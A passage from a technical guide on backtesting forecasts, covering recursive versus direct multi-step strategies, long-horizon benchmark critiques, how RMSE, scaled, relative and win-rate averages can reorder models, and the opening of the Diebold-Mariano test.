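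The choice between scoring the whole path and scoring only the final step should depend on how the forecast will be used. A power company that buys electricity for every hour of the coming week cares about the whole path. A firm that leases a laptop for a year and then sells it cares mainly about the price on the last day. A good path score is also easier to get, because the score includes the early steps, which any sensible method forecasts well.

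### Recursive and direct forecasts

The recursive (or iterated) strategy uses a one-step-ahead model to forecast several steps ahead. The forecaster predicts the next value, feeds that prediction back in as if it were data, and repeats. In the direct strategy, the forecaster trains a separate model for each horizon h to predict y(t+h) from what is known at t. Many neural networks use a variant called multi-output forecasting, in which one model predicts the values for all H horizons at once.

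The recursive and direct strategies give the same forecast when the one-step model is exactly right, but they can differ when it isn't. Suppose a series with an average of zero has a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring values and 0.5 between values two steps apart, and the forecaster uses only the last value. The recursive forecast two steps ahead is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the last value. The direct forecast is 0.5 times the last value, which is the best possible for this input. The MSE is 0.770 times the variance of the series for the recursive forecast and 0.750 times for the direct one, so the recursive MSE is about 3 percent higher.

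Errors in estimated parameters also carry forward. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) notes that a forecast for a year ahead takes 365 recursive steps with daily data but only 12 with monthly data. Daily data provide more observations, so the estimates are more precise, but any remaining error is carried through many more steps. The paper describes the result as exponential divergence, but this happens only in some cases. If the true coefficient is 0.99, the estimate is 0.995 and the last value is 100, the forecast error is 0.5 after one step, 24 after 100 and 13.5 after 365, because both forecasts eventually return to the average. If the estimate is 1.005, the forecast grows exponentially, reaching more than six times the starting value within a year.

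The usual rule is that recursive forecasts have higher bias and lower variance than direct forecasts. Direct models learn a noisier relationship from slightly fewer examples, since each example needs an outcome h steps after its inputs. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and Abdallah, 2025) shows that the rule does not always hold. It splits the expected error into unavoidable noise, a gap due to the form of the model, and variance from estimating the model's parameters. For linear models, the gap is the same under both strategies. For nonlinear models, applying the same function repeatedly can represent more complex relationships than applying it once, so the recursive forecast may have the lower bias. The recursive forecast's variance is the one-step variance multiplied by a factor that depends on how parameter errors build up over the steps,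 and it can exceed the direct forecast's variance.

Theory does not settle the choice, so the tester can run both strategies on the validation data. Recursion may well be more accurate at short horizons and direct forecasting at long ones. Any comparison of models should also state which strategy each model uses. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work by Zeng and others, who argued that transformers, a type of neural network, owed most of their gains in long-range forecasting to developers comparing their direct forecasts with recursive forecasts from older methods. In that study, simple linear models trained directly for each horizon beat every transformer.

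### A one-year test on second-hand electronics

Buczyński and colleagues' study reports path and endpoint scores side by side. It uses 357 daily series of asking prices for used phones and laptops, collected from Polish websites from January 2022 to March 2025. The study compares four statistical methods (naive, ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, which combines a straight-line trend with smoothing), which forecast recursively, with seven neural networks, which predict all steps at once. The main measure was mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual price.

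The study used three protocols. The first trains a model for each horizon and scores every day up to it. The second uses the same models but scores only the last day. The third trains each model once, for 365 days, and scores that forecast at each of the shorter horizons. These are the MAPEs under the first two protocols for the naive forecast and for N-BEATS, a neural network that builds its forecast from a stack of simple blocks:

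| Horizon (days) | N-BEATS, whole path | Naive, whole path | N-BEATS, last day | Naive, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| 7 | 1.57% | 1.55% | 2.41% | 2.37% |
| 30 | 3.33% | 3.53% | 5.19% | 5.80% |
| 90 | 4.90% | 5.92% | 7.13% | 8.94% |
| 180 | 6.78% | 9.42% | 8.47% | 16.40% |
| 365 | 8.51% | 17.51% | 12.73% | 29.92% |

At the one-day horizon, ten of the eleven methods scored between 0.72 and 0.74 percent, and at seven days the naive forecast tied for first place. This is partly because Buczyński and colleagues replaced each price with its average over the previous 30 days, so tomorrow's value shares 29 of its 30 days with today's and can differ from it only slightly.

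At 365 days, N-BEATS had a path error of 8.51 percent, compared with 14.94 percent for Theta, the best statistical method. The study reports this 43 percent reduction as its main result. On the last day alone, the gap was wider, at 12.73 percent compared with 28.17 percent. Other neural networks did not have this advantage. N-HiTS, a closely related model that was as good as N-BEATS at 90 and 180 days, had a path error of 17.58 percent at 365 days, slightly worse than the naive forecast. Two older kinds of network reached 37 percent.

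N-BEATS beat the naive forecast less consistently on RMSE than on MAPE. At 365 days, its path RMSE was 421 zlotys against 722 for the naive forecast, and its MAPE was also lower. At 180 days, its path RMSE was only 3 percent lower (389 against 400), although its MAPE was 28 percent lower. At 90 days, scored on the last day, N-BEATS had the lower MAPE but the higher RMSE (423 against 401). RMSE in zlotys depends mostly on expensive laptops and phones, whereas MAPE gives a cheap phone the same weight as an expensive one.

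At 365 days, the ratio of endpoint to path RMSE was 1.53 for the naive forecast. That is between the 1.41 a random walk would give and the 1.73 a steady trend would give, as expected for used devices that lose value. The ratio for N-BEATS was 1.16, so its error grew much more slowly, probably because it captured part of the decline in prices.

The third protocol tests whether one model trained to forecast 365 days ahead can replace the models trained for shorter horizons. At 30 days, N-BEATS had a last-day error of 6.30 percent when trained this way and 5.19 percent when trained for 30 days. The two protocols must have scored different dates, because the naive forecast, which needs no training, also had a higher error in the one-year protocol (7.25 percent) than in the 30-day protocol (5.80 percent). Relative to the naive forecast, the one-year model's error was 13 percent lower and the 30-day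 model's 10 percent lower. Buczyński and colleagues' conclusion that a single model is enough seems reasonable for N-BEATS on these data.

The one-year results are much less certain than the short-range ones. The study describes three one-year windows with origins 30 days apart, so neighboring windows share 335 of their 365 days. All 357 series also went through the same market conditions. The stated test period, from 1 July 2024 to the end of March 2025, is only 274 days long, so some of the scored dates must come from before it, and the study does not make clear whether tuning used them too. During tuning, N-BEATS averaged 26 percent at this horizon, compared with about 29 percent for four other networks, so its large lead may depend on the chosen settings or on the period. A test on another few years of data would show whether the lead is real.

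### The long-horizon benchmarks

Several of the papers that established the 96-to-720-step convention did not check the simplest baseline. Autoformer, a transformer published in 2021, was tested on daily exchange rates up to 720 trading days ahead, with no naive forecast for comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues added one and reran the model. These are the MSEs over the whole path, on rescaled data:

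| Horizon (trading days) | Naive | Autoformer, rerun | Autoformer, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.078 | 0.149 | 0.197 |
| 192 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.300 |
| 336 | 0.287 | 0.460 | 0.509 |
| 720 | 0.817 | 1.552 | 1.447 |

The naive forecast's RMSE was 21 to 28 percent lower than the rerun model's at all four horizons. The naive forecast's MSE at 192 steps was roughly double its MSE at 96 steps, and at 336 steps it was 3.7 times as large as at 96. The path formula for a random walk gives similar ratios of 2.0 and 3.5.

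A later model, FiLM, had a published MSE of 0.727 at 720 steps, which would have beaten the naive forecast, but Hewamalage and colleagues ran its code five times and got MSEs between 1.100 and 1.491. They also ran a seasonal ARIMA on ETTh1, which has clear daily and yearly patterns. The seasonal ARIMA's MSE at 720 steps was 0.140, while the published figure for Informer was 0.269. Informer's developers had compared their model with a non-seasonal ARIMA.

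These models are several years old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. More recent criticism concerns the benchmarks. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) estimates the lowest error achievable on a series from the complexity of its patterns. Models' errors on nearly all the variables in the ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange-Rate datasets are already below this estimate, so further gains are likely to be small. However, the estimate is based on how well existing models perform, so a new kind of model could lower it.

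Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that researchers now compete over differences too small to matter. On one of the ETT datasets, three recent methods had MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 at 96 steps. They also object to judging long-range forecasts only by average error, and propose checking whether a forecast preserves trends and seasonal patterns, whether it helps with the decision it is meant to inform, and how its error varies between windows. Some of these criteria would be hard to score objectively. A forecast can have a realistic seasonal shape and still be far from the actual values, so these criteria can add to an error measure but not replace it.

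*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detail can affect accuracy more than a model's main design. Some models share all their parameters across series, while others add a few for each series, and papers often don't mention which they use. On hourly electricity data at 96 steps, removing these extra parameters from a model called TimeMixer raised its MSE from 0.151 to 0.180. On road traffic data, adding them to another model, iTransformer, raised its MSE from 0.409 to 0.435. A reader who compares published scores may therefore credit an architecture with a gain that comes from this choice. Both Moretti and colleagues and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto cite a 2026 study by Brigato and others, which found that no model was consistently best when all were compared fairly.

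The critics see some value in the benchmarks. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto accept that common datasets and horizons made results easier to compare, and Moretti and colleagues say that progress in many applications is real. Hewamalage and colleagues consider a shared setup good practice but warn that later papers inherit its flaws. For a tester, the most useful changes are easy to make: running the naive and seasonal naive forecasts at every horizon, and treating differences in the third decimal place as ties.

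### Levels or changes

A forecaster can score the same forecasts as levels (sales of 500, 510, 530) or as changes from one period to the next (+10, +20). One step ahead the choice makes no difference, because the last value is known and the error in the change equals the error in the level. Further ahead, it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models make these errors from one origin:

| | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | MSE |
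|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, levels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Model B, levels | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Model A, changes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Model B, changes | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3.00 |

The error in each change is the error in the level minus the error in the level one step earlier. Model A misses the first change and then gets every movement right, so it has the lower error on changes. Model B moves in the wrong direction but stays closer to the actual values, so it has the lower error on levels. Clements and Hendry (1993) showed more generally, in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, that one method can have the lowest MSE for levels while another has the lowest for changes or for some other combination of the variables.

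They proposed a measure that doesn't depend on this choice. For every pair of horizons i and j, the tester averages the product of the errors e(t,i) and e(t,j) over all origins t. This gives an H × H table with the ordinary MSE at each horizon on its diagonal, and the measure is the table's determinant. With two horizons, the determinant is ab − c², where a and b are the two MSEs and c is the average product of the two errors. Switching to changes replaces b with a + b − 2c and c with c − a. The determinant becomes a(a + b − 2c) − (c − a)², which simplifies to ab − c² again, but the average MSE changes from (a + b)/2 to (2a + b − 2c)/2.

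Armstrong and Fildes (1995) replied in *Correspondence On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* that keeping the same ranking after such a transformation is only one of several desirable properties of an error measure, that it was unclear how Clements and Hendry's simulations related to real data, and that earlier studies had already found MSE unsuitable for comparing methods across series. These are good reasons not to adopt the determinant as a standard measure, but the reversal in the table above is simple arithmetic and still holds. Hendry and Martinez cite other critics who complained that the determinant gives too much weight to one-step errors.

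The determinant also needs a lot of data. For a single series, it is zero whenever there are fewer origins than horizons, however accurate the models are. The nine-value example has just enough data, with three origins and three horizons, but a 365-day path would need at least 365 origins. Hendry and Martinez developed a way to estimate the determinant from fewer errors. Their method ranked forecasts correctly in most of their simulations, but it relies on extra assumptions about how errors are related over time.

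Most testers can avoid the problem by deciding what the forecast is for. A warehouse manager needs the level of demand, so levels are the right thing to score. An analyst who wants to know whether growth will speed up next quarter needs changes. If both matter, the tester can report an RMSE for each, though the model with the lowest RMSE may differ between the two.

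## Averaging errors across windows, horizons and series

A backtest produces a grid of errors for every series, and most reports reduce all of them to one "average RMSE". That term can refer to several different numbers. The tester can average all the squared errors and take the square root, or calculate an RMSE for each window, horizon or series and average those. The tester also has to choose whether to weight every error, every window or every series equally.

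### Three averages of nine errors

These are the squares of the naive forecast's nine errors from the worked example:

| Origin | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | Window RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 4.12 |
| Horizon RMSE | 1.41 | 1.91 | 4.55 | |

The nine squared errors sum to 79, so their mean is 8.78 and the pooled RMSE is 2.96. The mean window RMSE, the average of the last column, is 2.81. The mean horizon RMSE, the average of the bottom row, is 2.63. All three summarize the same nine errors, but the highest is 13 percent above the lowest.

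The difference comes from taking the square root before averaging instead of after. If one window has an MSE of 1 and another has 49, the average MSE is 25 and its root is 5. Taking the roots first gives 1 and 7, which average 4. MSE and MAE don't have this problem when the groups are the same size. In the table, the three window MSEs and the three horizon MSEs both average 8.78.

For groups of equal size, the gap has an exact form:

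(pooled RMSE)² = (mean group RMSE)² + variance of the group RMSEs

This holds because the pooled MSE is the mean of the squared group RMSEs, which equals the square of the mean group RMSE plus the variance of the group RMSEs. Variance can't be negative, so the pooled RMSE is never below the mean group RMSE, and the two are equal only when every group has the same RMSE. In the example, the pooled MSE of 8.78 splits into 7.92 + 0.86 for windows and 6.89 + 1.89 for horizons. The mean RMSE is lower for horizons than for windows because the naive forecast's accuracy varies more between horizons. In the extreme case where each error is its own group, the group RMSEs are the absolute errors, and their mean is the MAE, 2.33.

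The error of 7 contributes 49 of the total squared error of 79, or 62 percent. The pooled RMSE of the other eight errors is 1.94. Averaging window RMSEs reduces the influence of such an error without removing it. The window from origin 6, which contains this error, accounts for 65 percent of the squared error but 49 percent of the sum of the window RMSEs.

The choice of average can also change which method wins. Compare the naive forecast with one that adds 4 to the last known value at every horizon:

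| Average | Naive | Naive plus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled RMSE | 2.96 | 2.81 |
| Mean window RMSE | 2.81 | 2.70 |
| Mean horizon RMSE | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| MAE | 2.33 | 2.56 |

Adding 4 to the forecast raises the RMSE at horizon 1 from 1.41 to 3.56 and lowers it at horizon 3 from 4.55 to 2.16. Pooling gives the improvement at horizon 3 more weight than averaging the horizon RMSEs does, because the naive forecast's one large error is there.

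The pooled RMSE measures the size of a typical error, giving disproportionate weight to large ones. It suits a user whose costs rise with the square of each error, regardless of when the error occurs. The mean window RMSE describes a typical forecast run, which may be what a planner who receives a new three-month plan every month wants to know. The mean horizon RMSE is the average height of the curve of RMSE against horizon. Few decisions seem to depend on that average, so the curve itself is usually more useful.

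The pooled RMSE is also better suited to forecasts of the mean. With a horizon of one step, each window holds one error, so the mean window RMSE equals the MAE, which rewards forecasting the median. With a few steps per window, it behaves partly like the MAE and partly like the RMSE. A tester who has stated that the forecast targets the mean should therefore report the pooled RMSE, and can add the window and horizon RMSEs as supporting detail.

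### Groups of unequal size

The pooled RMSE is guaranteed to be at least the average of the group RMSEs only when the groups are equal in size. If the tester includes the incomplete windows at the end of the nine-value series, horizon 1 has five errors, horizon 2 has four and horizon 3 has three. The twelve squared errors total 183, so the pooled RMSE is 3.91. The horizon RMSEs are 3.03, 4.33 and 4.55, which average 3.97, and the window RMSEs average 4.05. Both averages exceed the pooled RMSE because they give more weight to each error in a small group, and here the smaller groups have the larger errors.

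Missing data have the same effect as incomplete windows. Gondal and colleagues had gaps in the hourly records for their Beijing air-quality forecasts. Nineteen of the 23 weeks had all 168 hours to score, and the other four had 144, 120, 120 and 48. They reported errors both pooled over hours and averaged over weeks. These are the results for models refitted every week, in micrograms per cubic metre (NeuralProphet adds neural-network components to Prophet):

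| Model | Pooled RMSE | Mean weekly RMSE | Pooled MAE | Mean weekly MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMAX | 46.88 | 41.66 | 30.43 | 30.60 |
| Prophet | 51.13 | 49.15 | 38.72 | 39.01 |
| NeuralProphet | 56.51 | 52.54 | 41.95 | 42.38 |

The pooled and weekly-averaged MAE differ by at most 1 percent. The difference comes entirely from the partial weeks, since an hour in the 48-hour week counts 3.5 times as much in the weekly average as an hour in a full week. The pooled and weekly-averaged RMSE differ by 4 to 11 percent, mostly because the weekly version takes the root before averaging across weeks. SARIMAX's RMSE is 8 percent below Prophet's when pooled and 15 percent below it when averaged by week. Its lead is smaller when pooled because its errors varied more from week to week than Prophet's, and pooling gives the worst weeks more weight.

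One pair of models ranked differently on pooled and weekly MAE. After a correction for recent bias, the version of NeuralProphet fitted only once had a lower pooled MAE than Prophet (37.62 against 37.69) but a higher weekly MAE (38.29 against 38.07). The result is best read as a tie, because NeuralProphet's MAE varied much more between training runs than it differed from Prophet's. When Gondal and colleagues trained NeuralProphet three times with different random seeds, its corrected pooled MAE ranged from 35.46 to 38.02.

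### Weighting windows or weighting series

Series often have different numbers of windows, because some products are new and some records stop early. Suppose an established product has ten windows, each with an RMSE of 2, and a new product has a single window with an RMSE of 13. The average RMSE is 3 over all eleven windows, but 7.5 if we first average within each product and then across the two products.

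*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether pretrained models can predict which of the next 64 periods will contain any activity in series that are mostly zeros, such as the daily sales of slow-moving goods. It used average-precision skill rather than RMSE. This measure scores how well a method ranks the 64 periods from most to least likely to be active, where 0 is no better than a random order and 1 is a perfect one. The study compared the point forecasts of twelve pretrained models with a simple reference that needs no training, such as a weekly profile or a ramp that ranks earlier periods above later ones.

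On Wikipedia page views, with 41,816 windows from 1,597 series, the best model was TimesFM-2.5. These are the skills when every window counts equally and when every series does:

| Weighting | Reference | TimesFM-2.5 minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal windows | 0.015 | +0.0064 |
| Equal series | 0.078 | −0.0395 |

With equal weight per series, the reference beat all twelve models. Schoess and von Wangenheim traced the reversal to 145 windows in which a page had views for a while and then none for the rest of its record. The ramp ranks such windows perfectly. Most of them belong to series with only one or two windows. Because a series has 26 windows on average, the change to equal-series weighting makes the only window of a short series count 26 times as much. After they removed the 145 windows and five similar ones, 0.4 percent of the total, the difference was −0.0021, indistinguishable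 from zero.

Neither weighting is wrong, but the 145 windows are doubtful evidence because 68 percent of the zeros in this dataset stand for missing records. Some of the ramp's skill may therefore come from predicting where the data stopped. On the other four datasets, both weightings gave the same direction for the comparison between the models and the reference, apart from one small change on a second measure.

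Schoess and von Wangenheim also show that the window average minus the series average equals the covariance between each series' number of windows and its average score, divided by the mean number of windows per series. The formula applies to any score computed per window, including RMSE. In the two-product example, the covariance is −24.75 and the mean number of windows is 5.5, which gives 3 − 7.5 = −4.5. A practical check is to plot each series' score against its number of windows. If the two are unrelated, the weighting hardly matters.

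Weighting every window equally better estimates accuracy over the forecasts the company will make, if the mix of old and new products stays the same. Weighting every series equally measures accuracy for a typical product, but products with only one or two windows make that average noisy.

### Series of different sizes

The series with the largest errors dominate a pooled RMSE, even if every series has the same number of errors. Suppose a new model cuts the RMSE from 100 to 90 on one series but raises it from 1 to 2 on another. With equal numbers of errors, the pooled RMSE falls from 70.7 to 63.7, a 10 percent improvement. The ratios of new to old RMSE are 0.9 and 2, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.34, so the new model is 34 percent worse by that measure.

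The right summary depends on how much the errors in each series matter. If both series are sales in dollars, reducing the error by 10 on the large one outweighs increasing it by 1 on the small one, and the pooled figure is relevant. Hewamalage and colleagues accept that a business may reasonably care most about its largest series. If the series have different units, the pooled figure is meaningless. Suppose the small series is a weight in kilograms and someone converts it to grams. Its RMSE becomes 1,000 for the old model and 2,000 for the new one, and the pooled RMSE now rises from 711 to 1,416 instead of falling, even though the forecasts are the same and the ratios are still 0.9 and 2.

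Some measures remove the units without solving this problem. The normalized RMSE, as Hewamalage and colleagues define it, divides the pooled RMSE by the average size of the actual values across all series. The divisor is the same for every model, so the large series still decide the ranking. Another common measure, the root relative squared error, divides the RMSE by the standard deviation of the actual values, which can make forecasts of trending series look excellent. If a series rises by 1 at each step from 1 to 100, the naive one-step forecast misses every rise and is always off by 1. The values have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the measure is only 0.035.

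### Scaled errors

Scaled errors give each series its own divisor, the typical error of a naive forecast on the training data. The two standard versions are the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE):

MASE = mean of |e| over the forecasts / mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over the training data

RMSSE = √( mean of e² over the forecasts / mean of (y(t) − y(t−m))² over the training data )

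The divisor depends on the season length m. With m = 1 it is the error of the plain one-step naive forecast, and with m = 12 on monthly data it is the error of the seasonal naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues define both measures with m = 1, while Shchur and colleagues use the seasonal period for MASE in fev-bench, so two reports can have different MASE values for the same forecasts.

In the worked example, the training values at origin 4 are 17, 19, 18 and 20. The changes are 2, −1 and 2, so their mean square is 3. The errors from that origin have a mean square of 4.67, so the RMSSE is √(4.67/3), or 1.25. The naive forecast scores above 1 here because the divisor is based on one-step errors, while the forecasts go up to three steps ahead. For a random walk, the naive forecast's expected RMSSE over horizons 1 to H is about √((H + 1)/2), which is 2.5 for H = 12 and 3.8 for H = 28. An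 RMSSE of 1.5 at long horizons may therefore be a very good result, even though it is above 1.

The divisor also depends on the origin. The squared errors from origins 4 and 5 both total 14, but the RMSSE is 1.25 at origin 4 and 1.37 at origin 5, because the extra training value lowers the mean squared change from 3 to 2.5. A tester comparing windows should use one fixed divisor per series, computed from the data before the holdout point.

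Scaled errors fail in three main situations. One is a series that hardly ever changes in the training data. If a product sold one unit on a single day out of 100, only two of the 99 daily changes are nonzero, and the mean absolute change is 0.02. Errors of half a unit a day then give a MASE of about 25. The RMSSE is about 3.5 because taking the square root makes the divisor larger. A product with no sales gives a divisor of zero under both measures. Shchur and colleagues checked that no task in fev-bench had this problem.

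A sudden change of level also makes the divisor misleading. Suppose a product's sales used to change by about 1 unit from one day to the next, and then jump to 200 a day when a supermarket chain begins to stock it. A forecast with an RMSE of 20, or 10 percent of sales, gets an RMSSE of 20. If 99 other products have an RMSSE of 0.8, this product raises the average from 0.80 to 0.99. The third situation is an outlier in the training data, which inflates the divisor and makes every later forecast look better. This affects RMSSE more than MASE because RMSSE squares the outlier.

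The order of averaging matters here too. Hewamalage and colleagues write RMSSE with one root over the scaled squared errors of all series. The M5 competition took a root for each series and then averaged the results, weighting each series by its sales in dollars. It applied this measure, called weighted RMSSE (WRMSSE), to forecasts at twelve levels, from single products to total sales for a store or the whole company.

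Sprangers and colleagues compared five untuned methods on M5 and reported several averages for the same forecasts. MASE and RMSE are plain averages over 30,490 series and three origins. WRMSSE covers only the last origin, as does the final column, which gives total forecast sales as a share of actual sales:

| Method | MASE | RMSE | WRMSSE | Forecast total / actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS (neural network) | 0.874 | 1.421 | 1.888 | 0.70 |
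| Exponential smoothing | 1.050 | 1.382 | 0.673 | 0.99 |
| Croston's method | 1.073 | 1.412 | 0.957 | 1.03 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.196 | 1.781 | 0.847 | 0.99 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 1.568 | 1.534 | 1.045 | 1.06 |

NHITS ranks first on MASE, third on RMSE and last on WRMSSE, partly because MASE uses absolute error and the other two use squared error. By default NHITS trains on absolute error, which pulls its forecasts for slow-moving goods toward zero. Sprangers and colleagues note that confirming this explanation would require retraining with a different loss.

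An average of per-series errors also doesn't show whether the errors cancel when the series are added together. If 100 products are each forecast one unit too low, each has an RMSE of 1 and the total is 100 units too low. If the errors have the same size but random signs, the average RMSE is still 1, but the total is typically off by only about 10 units. A company that plans warehouse space or revenue from the total needs to score the forecast of the total as well.

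### Errors relative to a baseline

The relative RMSE divides a model's RMSE by a baseline's RMSE on the same targets. A value below 1 means the model had the lower RMSE. Because both errors cover the same horizons and level shifts, the relative RMSE avoids the two problems that MASE and RMSSE have with long horizons and sudden changes.

The ratio of a model's error to the baseline's is infinite if the baseline is perfect, which can happen when the naive forecast repeats a zero and the product sells nothing. A weak baseline also makes any model look good. Testers should sum the squared errors before dividing, because ratios of individual errors are unstable when the baseline happens to be almost exactly right.

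With several windows, horizons or series, the tester has to average the ratios, and the result again depends on how the errors are grouped. The forecast that adds 4 to the last value has a pooled RMSE 0.95 times the naive forecast's. The geometric mean of its ratios is 0.97 across the three windows but 1.16 across the three horizons, because a ratio of 2.5 at horizon 1 outweighs a ratio of 0.5 at horizon 3.

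### Why ratios need a geometric mean

The arithmetic mean of error ratios depends on which model is the baseline. If a model halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model looks 25 percent worse than the baseline. If the two models are swapped, the baseline looks 25 percent worse than the model. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

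Taking the arithmetic mean of the error ratios can also make the ranking of models depend on the baseline. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 3 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 2 and 2. With baseline errors of 1 and 4, the mean ratios are 0.88 for A and 1.25 for B, so A ranks first. With baseline errors of 4 and 1, they are 1.63 and 1.25, so B ranks first. The geometric means are 0.87 for A and 1.00 for B with either baseline. The baseline doesn't affect the ranking by geometric mean because the geometric mean of each model's errors is divided by the same number, the geometric mean of the baseline's errors.

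A geometric mean can still give tasks different weights. AvgRelMAE, one of the measures that Hewamalage and colleagues list, weights each series' ratio by the number of forecasts for that series. In the example with ratios of 0.9 and 2, the plain geometric mean is 1.34, a large loss. If 90 percent of the forecasts were for the large series, the weighted mean would be 0.975, a small gain.

Reports often average percentage improvements instead of ratios, and the order of calculation matters for these as well. Fujimoto and Nishi (2026), in *EPOC*, tested a method that corrects a neural network's next forecast using a compressed record of its latest errors. The correction cut MSE by an average of 15.4 percent over 96 combinations of dataset, network and training run. Averaging the MSEs in their published results first and then computing the cut gives 18.1 percent. The gap comes largely from the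 network PatchTST on a household appliance dataset, the pairing with the highest MSE, where the correction cut MSE by 58 percent.

Fujimoto and Nishi state the order of their calculations and warn that the two orders generally give different results. They also report error reductions against each baseline separately. Their correction cut MSE by 15.4 percent relative to the uncorrected network, and a rival correction called COSA cut it by 11.7 percent, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. Measured relative to COSA's error instead, their correction cut MSE by an average of 4.2 percent.

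### Skill scores

A skill score turns the geometric mean into a number where higher is better. For R tasks with error ratios r₁ to r_R,

skill score = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_R)^(1/R)

A model with ratios of 0.9 and 2 has a skill score of −0.34. Shchur and colleagues use seasonal naive as the baseline in fev-bench and compute each ratio from the model's average MASE on a task.

The geometric mean is sensitive to ratios near zero. If a model forecasts one task perfectly, its ratio on that task is zero, so the geometric mean is zero and the skill score is a perfect 1, whatever happens on the other 99 tasks. Shchur and colleagues therefore clip every ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100. Even with clipping, a model that matches the baseline on 99 tasks and is perfect on one gets a skill score of 0.045. If any ratio is clipped, the ranking may also depend on the baseline again.

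A benchmark needs a rule for models that crash or run out of time. Shchur and colleagues substitute the seasonal naive's error, so the ratio of the model's error to the seasonal naive's is 1. This is simple and keeps the set of tasks the same for every model, but a model that would have done worse than the seasonal naive gets a better score by failing.

### Win rates

A win rate counts how often a model has the lower error. In fev-bench it is the share of comparisons a model wins against every other model on every task, with a tie counting as half a win. It is easy to explain, and no single extreme task can dominate it. Shchur and colleagues point out two weaknesses: it ignores the size of the differences, and it changes when someone adds a model to the benchmark. Adding models can even reverse the order of two existing ones, as in this example with made-up errors:

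| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Task 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Task 3 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Win rate, A and B only | 67% | 33% | – | – |
| Win rate, all four | 67% | 78% | 44% | 11% |

With only A and B in the benchmark, A is ahead because it wins two of the three tasks. Adding C and D puts B ahead, although A's and B's forecasts haven't changed, because B beats both new models on every task while A loses to both on task 3. Adding models doesn't affect a direct comparison between A and B, and fev-bench reports such pairwise win rates too. By the geometric mean of error ratios, B is ahead even before C and D are added. Its errors are 10 percent higher than A's on tasks 1 and 2 but 29 percent lower on task 3, which gives a mean ratio of 0.95.

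It therefore makes sense to report win rates and skill scores together. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) reported both for their pretrained model on fev-bench, a benchmark that some of them helped build. Scored by MASE, Chronos-2 came first on both measures, but TiRex was second by win rate, 9 percentage points behind, and TimesFM-2.5 was second by skill score, 5.2 points behind.

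They added a third measure, improvability, which is the gap between a model's error and that of the best model on each task. Chronos-2 averaged 4.5 percent and TimesFM-2.5, the next best, 10.5 percent. A model has low improvability if it is never far from the best, even if it seldom wins. Like the win rate, improvability depends on which models are in the comparison, since adding one very good model raises the figures for the others.

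### What a report has to state

Another tester can reproduce an average error only if the report gives:

- the first and last origin, the step, the horizons, and whether incomplete windows count
- how many errors there are at each horizon and for each series, and how the test treats missing values
- which errors share a root, the order of the averages after that, and the weights at each step
- for scaled errors, the season length m, the data behind the divisor, and what happens when the divisor is zero
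- for relative errors and skill scores, the baseline, the type of mean, any clipping limits, and the rule for failed forecasts
- for win rates, the full list of models and the treatment of ties

Most of these details fit in a sentence or two. In the worked example, the naive forecast has a pooled RMSE of 2.96, which is the square root of the mean of nine squared, unscaled errors from origins 4, 5 and 6 (step 1) at horizons 1 to 3, using complete windows only.

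## Testing whether one model is more accurate than another

Two models almost never have exactly the same average error, so one comes out ahead in nearly every backtest, even if they are equally accurate in the long run. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, compares two sets of American inflation forecasts, one based on a survey (MSE 1.80) and the other on bond prices (MSE 1.92). A gap that small could easily be luck. Ashley's simulations show how large a gap typically has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, but judging a particular pair of forecasts requires a test on their actual errors.

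### The loss differential

At a fixed horizon h, the loss differential is the difference between two models' squared errors from the same origin:

d(t) = e₁(t,h)² − e₂(t,h)²

A positive d means model 1 had the larger error. The mean of d over N origins, written d̄, equals the difference between the two models' MSEs. If the models are equally accurate, the expected value of d is zero, so we test whether d̄ is further from zero than chance would explain. The same approach works with absolute errors or a cost in dollars.

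Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It divides the mean loss differential by an estimate of its standard error:

DM = √N · d̄ / ω, where ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍h−1₎)

Here γ₀ is the variance of d, and γⱼ is its autocovariance at lag j, calculated as the sum of (d(t) − d̄)(d(t−j) − d̄) over all available origins, divided by N. If the models are equally accurate and N is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

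The test assumes that throughout the holdout d has a constant mean, a finite variance and autocovariances that depend only on the distance between origins. The models' own errors can be less stable. If a turbulent year raises both models' squared errors by the same amount, the increase cancels in d. Diebold recommends plotting d over time to look for trends and breaks. A trend or break means that one model has gained on the other, which an average over the whole holdout hides.

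### Why overlapping windows hold less information

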